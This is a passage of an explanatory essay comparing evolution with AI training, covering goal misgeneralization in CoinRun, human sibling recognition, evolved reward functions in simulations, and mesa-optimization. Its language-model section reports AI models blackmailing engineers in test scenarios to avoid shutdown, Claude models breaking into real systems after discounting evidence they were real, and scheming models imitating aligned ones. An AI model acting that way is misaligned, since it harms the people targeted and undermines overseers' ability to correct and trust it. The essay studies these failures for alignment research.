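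The agent often hits the coin by accident, because the coin may lie on its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored 3.63 percentage points higher only because it was better at staying alive, so an agent could score nearly 60% with almost no tendency to seek the coin.

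When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results support Pope, because the added training examples separated the coin from the right-hand end, and selection had no such examples for ice cream. Varying the position helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was at first always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

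The researchers also knew which proxy to break. That is harder to know in advance than it looks, and CoinRun has its own version of the bear-fat problem. The network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. From the same rewards, the critic learned to value the end wall and the actor learned to move right. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Those estimates suggested that the agent would seek out the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there.

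Another of their games is closer to the human taste for sugar. The agent earned points for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it could never use, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

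Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison with evolution themselves, and they name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce abilities that still work in new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in those new situations. Even when both conditions hold, the system might learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn, and the proxy is often easier because it may involve simpler features or occur more often than the reward.

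### Language models

The CoinRun agents were small networks trained on a single game. A large language model is trained on so much text that few situations are wholly new to it, and its developers can keep training it after release. Distribution shift can still occur, because people may use the model in situations that differ from those in which its developers trained its behavior.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, put models from several developers into fictional scenarios in which some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the risk of trying to fix this by training a model on similar scenarios. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on ethical dilemmas like those in the test reduced the misbehaviour the test measured, but the model did no better than before on separate audits that did not resemble the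 training. Developers who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was solved.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, carried over much further, improving its behaviour in situations very unlike those in the documents. Fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably had a similar effect. In CoinRun, by contrast, the useful examples were more levels of the same game with the coin moved. For a language model, training on material that explains how to behave may improve its behaviour in more new situations than practice on particular cases.

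*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further reason to think that narrow results are avoidable. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also reduced these failures on a held-out benchmark, in audits with many turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours for the task. However, researchers could already name and measure all ten failures, so the agents knew what to train against.

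Outside such well-defined problems, the record at the end of 2026 is less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement without a measured rate, but it comes from people who investigate these failures inside the company.

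Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems among the unwanted behaviour that has prompted their work. Anthropic described four such incidents in its September 2026 assessment. It had told Claude models that they were in a simulated security exercise, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. The surroundings had changed without the developers noticing. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, so unlike the beetles, they were not simply fooled.

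AI training therefore has a counterpart to this driver. The CoinRun agent, like the mayfly, formed a fixed disposition where two things went together and kept it in a place where they did not. The evidence from language models is less clear. Training on a narrow set of dilemmas may leave a model with good conduct that depends on cues peculiar to those dilemmas, but the audits show only that the improvement did not spread, which could have other causes.

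### Why the missing motive is older than the change

The CoinRun agent's parameters stayed the same from the end of training to the test, so moving the coin could not have changed what the agent pursued. It was already running to the right in training, but nobody could tell because that always led it to the coin. Female mayflies likewise follow polarized light whether they lay their eggs on a creek or a road.

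In people, too, changed surroundings can reveal a difference between what they want and what selection favoured, but cannot have created it, because people lacked the goal of inclusive fitness long before the change. The long periods when surroundings changed little better explain why the goal is missing than the recent change does. While eating, sex and care for children reliably led to descendants, a mind that also aimed at descendants would have gained little. If modern people returned to ancestral surroundings, their appetites might serve their genes well again, but they would still not have inclusive fitness as a goal.

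## What genes can specify: how people recognize siblings

Inclusive fitness depends on relatedness, which nobody can see. Someone who wanted to maximize their inclusive fitness would have to tell a full sister from a half-sister, a cousin or a stranger. Genes cannot specify who a child's siblings are, because the child receives its genes at conception, often before its siblings exist. At most, genes can build a brain that treats someone as a sibling when it detects some cue.

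Helping a stranger as if he were a brother uses up food and time without spreading the helper's genes. Siblings who don't recognize each other may have children together, and those children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents. Selection should therefore have favoured some way of recognizing siblings. To find out what it is, researchers look for cases where a possible cue doesn't match actual relatedness.

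### Mole-rats and Taiwanese marriages

Damaraland mole-rats live underground in southern Africa, in groups that usually consist of one breeding pair and their grown offspring, so nearly every potential mate within reach is close kin. For *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats* (2024), Leedale, Vullioud and colleagues moved young pups between captive colonies, so that some siblings grew up apart and some unrelated animals grew up together. When the pups were adults, the researchers put 31 male-female pairs into new tunnels.

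Pairs that had grown up apart mated whether or not they were siblings, while pairs that had grown up together almost never did, even if they were unrelated. The rise in hormones that accompanies ovulation occurred in 14 of the 15 females with an unfamiliar male and in one of the 16 with a familiar male.

Mole-rats, then, treat whoever grew up in the same colony as a sibling. An unrelated pair that will not breed leaves no descendants, so relying on this cue worked against the animals' fitness, and culture played no part. The cue failed only because the researchers had moved the pups. In an undisturbed colony, it identifies siblings correctly.

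Researchers cannot swap human babies, but a custom in northern Taiwan had a similar effect. In a "minor" marriage, the groom's family adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. In a "major" marriage, the couple usually met on their wedding day. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared the two to test Edward Westermarck's 1891 proposal that people feel little sexual attraction to those they lived with closely in early childhood.

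Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages, largely from household registers that the Japanese colonial government began in 1905. He reports in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* that women who had joined their husband's family early in childhood had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Fertility also rose with age at adoption, from 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage among women who arrived before their first birthday to 229 among those who arrived at three and 265 among those who arrived at ten.

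*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews several other reasons critics have proposed for why minor marriages went badly. These marriages had low status and attracted ridicule. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, which may have made the girls resent their future husbands. Some couples grew up believing they were brother and sister, and learned otherwise only around the time they had to consummate the marriage.

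Low status and ridicule affected every minor marriage, so they do not easily explain why the age at adoption made such a difference. Harsh treatment is harder to rule out, because a girl who arrived as a baby endured it for longer than one who arrived at ten, and she also spent longer growing up as a sister to her future husband. Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so growing up together seems to have reduced attraction without eliminating it.

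### The kibbutz records

Kibbutzim are collective rural communities in Israel. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children of the same age together in a communal house, and the children saw their parents for only a few hours a day. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised this way. He calculated that about 4% of the marriages, or some 110 couples, should have been within small peer groups. According to Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, he found only 14 couples from the same peer group, none of whom had spent all of their first six years together. (According to the abstract of Shepher's 1971 article, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, there were no couples from the same peer group.)

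Marriages are a poor measure of attraction, although these records became famous as evidence for Westermarck's hypothesis. Most people from kibbutzim did not marry very young, and nearly all first served in the army, where they met many other potential partners. In 1985 John Hartung reanalyzed Shepher's data and found that the rate of marriage within peer groups was close to what one would expect given the other partners available. Shepher believed the communities welcomed such marriages, but several other researchers reported strong disapproval of romance within the group.

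Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up with their peers from birth until at least the age of six. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one of these peers, and another fifth remembered moderate attraction. Most of the others were indifferent, and only two described aversion. Half of the 60 said they had not wanted to damage the group's unity. However, the interviewees were not a random sample. The study also did not measure how attracted they were to outsiders, so they could still have been less attracted to their peers than to strangers.

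A 2012 survey by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, which Shor also reviews, had only 49 participants and gave mixed results. The longer men had lived with a female peer, the less attractive they found her, but the relationship was reversed among women. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), participants rated sex between siblings 3.76 and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.86, although classmates had spent far more of their childhood together than siblings had. Growing up together does not explain this difference, which evidently comes from knowing who one's siblings are or having learned the taboo.

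The Taiwanese records are better evidence of a childhood cue, since families there pressed the couples to marry. But if a kibbutz child hardly lived with a brother and is still repelled by the idea of sex with him, the child must be relying on some other cue.

### Two cues to a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people use two cues to recognize siblings. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which strongly suggests that the baby is a sibling. Only the older child can use this cue, because the younger one was not alive when the older one was a baby. Younger children would therefore have to rely on the second cue, which is how many years they lived with the other child while growing up.

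The researchers asked more than 600 people about their families and how often they did favours for each sibling. Participants also rated how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling and how wrong they considered incest between other people. Among younger siblings, those who had lived longer with an older brother or sister were more generous to that sibling and more averse to incest. Among older siblings who had seen their mother caring for the baby, the number of years together made no difference.

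In 128 pairs, people who had seen their mother care for a younger sibling as a baby tended to report more generosity towards that sibling. The correlation was 0.32 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and it was still 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. Years together had a correlation of 0.24 with generosity, but this fell to 0.04 after they controlled for having seen the mother's care. These correlations are modest and based on people's own reports, so other causes account for much of the variation in how people treat their siblings.

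Among younger siblings, more years living with a sibling of the opposite sex went with stronger opposition to incest, but more years with a same-sex sibling did not. This is evidence against the idea that living together for many years matters only as a sign of a stable or traditional family, which could produce both generosity and strict morals. If that were the explanation, years with a sibling of either sex should go with stronger opposition. However, the same-sex comparison is based on only 30 people.

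How long people had lived with a sibling predicted their answers better than whether they believed the sibling was a genetic relative. Even among people who believed that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more generous toward them and more averse to incest. Living together can therefore act as a kinship cue even when people know that they are not genetically related.

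Lieberman and colleagues also argue that people cannot simply learn which cues to use. To find out whether living together is a good sign of kinship, a child would have to compare it with actual relatedness, which the child does not know. Parents are not a reliable guide either, as Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) explain in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*. Suppose a mother has two sons by one man and a daughter by another. All three are equally related to her, but each son has a relatedness of 1/2 to his brother and 1/4 to his half-sister. The mother's fitness is best served if a son treats both siblings alike, but his own is better served if he favors his brother.

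Sznycer and colleagues tested the cues again in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and found evidence that both influence generosity. Seeing one's father with a newborn had no effect. The team included Lieberman, who also worked on the original study. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families with half- and step-siblings, found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

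The evidence on incest is more mixed. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,863 adults, 13% of whom reported some sexual contact with a sibling. People who had lived close to their siblings reported it less often, but this relationship disappeared when the analysis controlled for other factors, including disgust at sibling incest. If living together works by producing disgust, controlling for disgust would hide its effect. The mother's care of a newborn did not predict contact even before any controls, so the controls cannot have hidden an effect there. The survey is an imperfect test of adult attraction, because much of the contact was childhood curiosity and about half of it was coercive.

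### Three limits on what genes can do

People use the term "genome bottleneck" for three different limits: genes hold little information, they cannot refer to concepts that a brain has yet to learn, and nothing a brain learns gets back into them.

The human genome holds too little information to specify each synapse, or connection between nerve cells, separately. It is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter carries 2 bits because there are four possible letters, for a total of about 6 billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

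3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

100 trillion synapses ÷ 6 billion bits ≈ 17,000 synapses per bit

Specifying which of 100 billion nerve cells a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits. At that rate, a complete wiring list would need about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes this argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and concludes that genes must specify rules for wiring a brain rather than most of the individual connections.

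Short rules can still produce quite specific behaviour. Zador gives the example of two deer mouse species that dig different kinds of burrow. Pups raised by a mother of the other species still grow up to dig their own species' kind.

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A small network stood in for the genome. It took the labels of any two units in a much larger network and computed the strength of the connection between them. The small network had orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the large one had connections, yet on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, the large network could perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. On harder problems, networks generated this way were also better at learning new tasks.

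Limited space in the genome is therefore a weak explanation for why people do not aim at inclusive fitness. It explains why genes leave so much to learning, but specifying one more goal might take few extra bits. Much of the human genome also has no known function, which suggests that it had room for more information.

A more serious obstacle is that genes would have to connect a goal to a concept the person has not learned yet. The AI researcher Alex Turner points out that genes can build a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because those signals always arrive by the same nerve cells. They cannot easily build one that responds whenever a person thinks about death or being cheated, because people learn these concepts later, and each brain may represent them differently and in a different place. In people born blind, brain areas take on very different functions, yet these people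 still care about others. In 2022 Turner estimated about a 3% chance that genes have direct access to several such thoughts.

Several readers thought Turner underestimated how well genes can access learned concepts indirectly. Long before animals could form abstract concepts, their bodies had systems for regulating hunger, fear and sex. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict the signals from these systems, so the thought of an armed stranger can make someone's heart race. Similarly, a simple circuit makes newly hatched chicks follow a large moving object nearby, normally their mother, and they then learn what she looks like, which is called imprinting. If the object is a human, they follow the human. Turner replied that imprinting starts from something the chick can see directly, and asked for evidence that genes can access more abstract ideas.

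If Lieberman and colleagues are right, sibling recognition is an intermediate case. A child can see the cue, but to use it the child must already have learned who its mother is, presumably from the care she gives. Genes can apparently specify how to recognize a sibling in two steps because each step starts with something the child perceives. Inclusive fitness has no such starting point, since it concerns gene copies in generations the person may never meet.

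The remaining limit is that learning does not change the genes a person passes on. Suppose a woman worked out over sixty years which of her choices had led to grandchildren. She could tell her family, but a later child or grandchild would not inherit that knowledge genetically. Genes could come to encode it only through mutation and selection.

### Why selection would make people want food

Even without these obstacles, selection might not have produced people who cared only about their descendants. *Information, Evolution and Utility*, by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), models this problem. In the model, selection determines how much an agent wants each outcome, which economists call the outcome's utility. The agent then chooses its actions using information about its situation that could not have been available to selection.

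If the agent correctly understood how all its actions affected its number of descendants, it would do best if only descendants gave it utility. But if it misjudges some of those effects, selection can correct its choices by attaching utility to intermediate goods, such as food.

Suppose a woman can climb a tree to pick fruit. The meal would add 0.03 to her expected number of descendants, and the risk of falling would subtract 0.01, so she should climb. She judges the risk correctly but thinks the meal would add only 0.005. If she cared only about descendants, she would not climb. Now suppose she also enjoys eating, and values the pleasure of this meal as much as 0.025 descendants. Added to the 0.005 she expects from the meal, that brings the fruit's value to her to 0.03, so she climbs. She would still stay on the ground if the tree were so dangerous that the risk of falling subtracted 0.05,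 because she would judge that risk correctly too.

The pleasure becomes harmful once she understands nutrition. She now knows that the meal would add 0.03, but the pleasure raises its value to her to 0.055, so she would climb the dangerous tree at a net loss of 0.02. Wanting food for its own sake is the better design only while people misjudge what food does for their descendants.

Our ancestors could not correct such errors by experience. A woman who has a few children over twenty years can hardly tell which meals contributed to them, whereas selection acted on the cumulative effects of eating over thousands of generations. Yudkowsky's account is that people have many desires because reward evolved before reasoning, but in this model selection would favour some of these desires even if it could design a reasoning creature from scratch, provided that the creature's beliefs remained unreliable.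 It is uncertain how much of human motivation this explains, because the model assumes that selection finds the best available design.

### A concept that no ancestor had

Pope has a simpler argument for why people do not value inclusive fitness. Selection can favour a trait only if individuals differ in it. None of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them could value it more than others did. Hamilton introduced the concept only decades ago, far too recently for selection to have had an effect since.

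A standard formula in animal breeding makes the same point:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's, and *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. If every animal is the same, the parents don't differ from the population, so *S* and *R* are both zero, however useful the trait would be.

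*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2019), connected early humans' lack of a concept of inclusive fitness to the limited information that genes can hold. Specifying a goal takes little information if the goal refers to something the learner will find out about anyway. Food and pain meet this condition because people perceive them. Nothing early humans saw or heard would have revealed that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread, so their genes would have had to contain the whole theory for them to pursue inclusive fitness.

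Pope's argument is convincing for the abstract concept of inclusive fitness, but ancestors could have valued things very close to it. They knew their children and grandchildren, and could have wanted as many of them as possible. That desire presumably varied, and if some of the variation was heritable, selection could have strengthened it. The argument therefore does not explain why the wish for many descendants is so weak that couples who could raise five children stop at two. Samuelson and Swinkels's model explains this better, since such a wish would have led to few extra descendants among people who already wanted sex and cared for their babies.

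Siblings provide a test of Pope's reasoning, because people did have the concept. Human societies have words for brothers and sisters, and people could have differed in how much they cared about those they believed to be kin. By Pope's reasoning, selection could have acted on those differences. Yet Lieberman and colleagues found that people's feelings followed the cues more closely than their beliefs. The lack of a concept therefore cannot be the only reason selection relies on cues. One possible reason is the access problem that Turner describes. Another is that the cues came first, as they did in mole-rats, and worked well enough that a belief about kinship added little. This conclusion has limits, since beliefs or the taboo clearly mattered in the kibbutz survey.

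### Training a model that already understands the aim

Gradient descent does not work through anything like a genome, so AI training has no close counterpart to the shortage of information or the loss of learning between generations. A network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, more than 250 times as much as human DNA, and training can adjust every parameter directly. When a training run ends, developers can copy the parameters and continue from there, which preserves what the network has learned.

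The access problem has a partial counterpart in AI training. In Turner's example, a developer wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the developer cannot write a program that finds the AI's future concept of a tree and rewards the AI according to how many trees it believes there are. Gradient descent can work without anyone locating the concept. If giving the concept more influence over the AI's behaviour would lower the loss, gradient descent will find the relevant parameters wherever they are. Natural selection could change only the genes that built a brain, and only through their eventual effects on reproduction.

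Language models also acquire concepts and goals in a different order than our ancestors did. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people value and what they want from AIs. They then train it to behave as they intend. When this second stage begins, the model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness, and usually of the company training it. Pope's reason why selection could not have succeeded does not apply here, because the model already has a concept of the intended aim for training to work on.

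That makes it possible for a model to adopt the aim, but a model can also understand an aim without adopting it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a law is for and spend her career helping clients avoid it. A model that understands what its developers want can use this knowledge because it shares their aim, or because it has learned to produce whatever earns a high score. As long as both lead to the same answers in training, gradient descent does not favor the first. A scheming model even depends on this understanding, since it would find it harder to imitate a model that shares the developers' aim if it did not know what they wanted.

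In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to use what older Claude models could understand. In one experiment, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the benefits carried over to very different situations. In another, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though it was not in the dilemmas itself during training.

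People who learn about inclusive fitness do not usually start pursuing it, but training on documents about values changed Claude's behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that a biology student who reads Hamilton keeps the same appetites and attachments, while training a model on a document adjusts the parameters that produce all of its behaviour and leaves no separate set of inherited desires fixed.

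These results are encouraging evidence that good behaviour can spread widely, even though other alignment training often has only narrow effects. They are weaker evidence that the models adopted the values, because the tests and audits measured behaviour, and a model that had only learned what Anthropic looks for could also have done well. To tell the two apart, testers would need situations where the model believes nobody is checking and acting on the values would lower its score.

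## Learning from reward: simulated creatures with evolved reward functions

Genes cannot specify what to do in every situation, so animals inherit a reward function and learn which actions score well. Biologists cannot read this function directly from a brain and can only estimate an animal's fitness. In a computer simulation, the programmer writes the rule for fitness and can inspect every creature's reward function. Researchers can therefore test whether learning from reward is enough by itself to make an animal's aims differ from maximizing fitness.

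### Inherited evaluations and learned actions

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that each inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the creature's moves, and the evaluation network scored its situation. After each move, the creature compared the new score with the previous one. Learning then adjusted the action network to make that move more likely if the score had risen and less likely if it had fallen. The evaluation network stayed the same for life. Offspring inherited their parents' starting networks with some random changes, but nothing that their parents had learned.

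The creatures received no external signal of what was good for them, so each learned from the scores given by its own evolved evaluation network. If the network gave high scores for being near a predator, the creature learned to approach predators and left few offspring. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived better than populations that could do only one.

The evaluation networks' task was easy because their inputs included the creature's health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) gave their creatures no such information. In one of their worlds, the creature's situation is a string of four binary digits, and each of its four actions flips one digit. A string with two 1s adds a point to fitness, a string with three or four 1s subtracts a point, and any other string leaves fitness unchanged.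 The creatures received only the digits, with no indication of which strings affected fitness. In some of the simulations, they still evolved evaluations accurate enough to learn from. These evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often improved the creatures' behaviour by making important features of the world easier to learn.

Learning can also preserve inherited faults. In simulations by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), populations that relied on evolution alone died out, while learning kept a population going. But learning also kept poorly adapted creatures alive, which weakened selection against their faults.

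### The Hungry-Thirsty world

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the reward function that gives a learner the highest fitness. They defined it like this:

*r*\* = the reward function *r* with the highest average *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is everything that happens in one creature's life while it learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness it achieves. The average is over many lives in randomly chosen environments. The creature has no access to *F* and tries only to collect as much reward as it can.

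Their Hungry-Thirsty world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions stay fixed during a creature's life but vary from one life to the next. At each step, the creature can move one square, eat or drink. Each meal relieves its hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

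The creatures use a standard method called Q-learning. For each action in each situation, they keep an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow. After every step they update it:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (*r* + 0.99 × best next *Q*)

The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose α is 0.1, all the estimates start at zero, and a creature receives a reward of 1 for its first meal. Its estimate for eating rises to 0.1. The next time it steps onto the food square, its estimate for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Each visit extends the effect of a meal to one earlier step, so a creature rewarded only for eating needs many visits to learn that drinking is worthwhile.

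Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward function based on fitness alone would ignore thirst, so the two numbers in each row would be equal. Many functions that took thirst into account produced more meals than the best one that ignored it. The top row matters most because the creatures are hungry almost all the time. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty, and 0.04 worked best. One drink then avoids about 10 steps of the penalty, or 0.4 in total, which is nearly as much as the 0.5 the creature gets for a meal. Because the benefit starts as soon as it drinks, the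 creature can learn to drink before it has learned how drinking leads to meals.

Rewarding water too strongly was harmful. Some reward functions kept creatures free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these creatures spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

Singh and colleagues found the best reward function by trying every candidate, which evolution does not do. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used simulated evolution in the same world to breed small programs that calculated the reward. The evolved functions did slightly better than the best one from the exhaustive search. When Niekum gave the programs random numbers as extra inputs, evolution soon produced programs that ignored them.

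In these simulations, selecting only for meals favoured creatures that were also rewarded for water. Their rewards differed from fitness, but this made their behaviour serve fitness better. Culture and changed surroundings cannot explain the difference, because the simulations contained neither. A shortage of genetic information cannot explain it either, because reward functions that exactly copied fitness were among the candidates and did worse. Human motives also differ from fitness, but human behaviour diverges from it too.

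### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the only food was inside two boxes, and the boxes contained none for the first half of a creature's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Creatures with this function kept opening boxes for 10,000 steps without gaining any fitness, so they were already opening them when the food appeared. Creatures with the best fitness-based reward had to learn then that opening boxes led to food. Singh and colleagues compare the early behaviour to play.

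In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues give exact scores for a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the end of the corridor. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans using a model of the world it builds from experience, but it does not remember which corridors it has just searched.

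| What the bird gets rewards for | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. After it finds a worm, it expects to find food in the same place again and gets stuck waiting there, but the next worm is always somewhere else.

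The novelty reward depends on *c*, the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation:

novelty = 1 − 1/*c*

Fitness in this simulation depends only on how many worms the bird eats, yet the best reward function gives eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. An action that the bird last took ten steps ago therefore earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is about six times the reward for a worm. Someone who inspected this reward function might wrongly conclude that evolution had selected birds mainly for exploring.

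Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, show that the novelty reward makes up for the bird's limitations. In one experiment, they let the bird see the worm, which could be up to eight moves away, but varied how many moves ahead the bird could plan. A bird that can plan only three moves ahead and is rewarded only for eating sees no difference between its options when the worm is further away, so it chooses at random. A reward for novelty makes it search systematically instead. In some cases, the novelty reward helped at least as much as planning two moves further ahead. Once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, no other reward function did better than rewarding eating alone.

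This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's economic model, in which our ancestors are like the short-sighted bird. Selection might not have favoured a pure desire for descendants even in a perfect planner. A bird that can plan eight moves ahead eats just as many worms with any reward function that leads it to make the same moves, so selection does not favour the one that matches fitness over the others.

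It is unclear how much these results apply to other learners. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, retested a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world with shorter lives, using several learning methods. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning performed with them, then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. For two more recent methods, PPO and A2C, the best of 107 reward functions was an exact copy of fitness. A reward function that departs from fitness may therefore compensate for a particular learner's weaknesses, and a learner with different weaknesses may do better without it.

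### From reward to what a learner wants

An animal's aims can differ from what selection favours in two ways. The first is the fitness-to-reward gap, where the inherited reward function scores highly something other than what selection favours. For example, selection may favour getting worms while the reward function rewards novelty. The second is the reward-to-wants gap, where the animal learns from the reward function but comes to pursue something other than what that function scores highly.

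The reward-to-wants gap arises because a learner cannot use its reward function to evaluate things it has not tried. *Reward Function Design* explains that the learner instead plans with learned estimates of how good each outcome would be. Training pulls these estimates towards the true reward in familiar situations, but they can be wrong in unfamiliar ones. A creature in the Hungry-Thirsty world that has always found food in the north-east corner will keep going there for a while after someone moves the food. The CoinRun network's high value for the end wall was a similar error.

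In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and that a learner need not want reward itself. For example, someone who has never taken heroin has no habit of seeking it, however strongly it would activate the brain's reward circuits. They can also foresee that addiction would destroy things they already care about, and so avoid the drug.

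Pope describes a button that would maximally activate a person's reward circuits but also kill a family member they loved. Most people would not press it, so people do not maximize their inherited reward any more than they maximize their fitness. But what they want still depends a lot on what they have found rewarding. Pope points out that someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without dogs, even if they become very powerful.

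The fitness-to-reward gap is enough to explain why people do not have inclusive fitness as a goal. Even a person who perfectly maximized reward would pursue food, comfort, sex and company, because the reward function scores these highly. The reward-to-wants gap helps explain why people with similar inherited reward functions grow up to want such different things, including some that no gene specifies. For example, a monk who gives up sex for his faith acts against one of the strongest rewards that selection produced.

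### Two childhoods or one creature that moved

People alive today learned what to want in modern surroundings, starting in infancy. Pope therefore objects to the common description of them as trained by selection in ancestral surroundings and now living in different ones, because it treats them as a single system trained in one place and used in another.

In machine learning terms, an ancestral human and a modern human are the products of two separate training runs, with similar learning rules and reward functions but different experiences. If a modern child likes ice cream and an ancestral child liked honey, neither child's aims changed after training. Two networks trained on different data should usually behave differently. On this view, the contrast between ancestral and modern people cannot show that a trained AI will start pursuing something new once people use it.

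The objection is sound for everything people learn during life, but their reward function evolved before they were born. Suppose the worms in the bird's world began to reappear in the same place every time. A bird could then eat at every step without moving, for a reward of 0.147 each time and nothing for novelty. If it walked around, it would still get about 0.89 for an action it had not taken for ten steps. Even a bird raised in this world from birth would spend most of its life walking and miss most of its meals, because the reward function it learns from evolved in a world where worms moved.

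Changed surroundings can therefore widen the gap between fitness and reward in people, as with the taste for sugar, even though every generation learns afresh. Pope's objection applies to the gap between reward and what people want. Individual lives provide better evidence about that gap. One could study, for instance, whether people keep the same aims after they emigrate or win the lottery.

### Two ways to compare selection with training

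Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection with the training run itself. Their main concern is trained networks that search for actions that score well by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer. Humans are their example from nature, because selection produced brains that make their own plans. A network's internal standard can differ from the training objective as long as its outputs score well on that objective.

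Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares natural selection to AI researchers. In this analogy, the genome corresponds to the code they write, including the learning algorithm and the reward function, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run. Pope agrees, partly because gradient descent changes an AI's thinking directly, as learning does in a brain. He once estimated that human learning should supply about 60% of our evidence on how an AI's aims relate to its training, and human evolution about 4%. He later gave much more weight to results from machine learning.

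The two comparisons put the gaps in different places:

| In people | If selection is like the training run | If selection is like the researchers |
|---|---|---|
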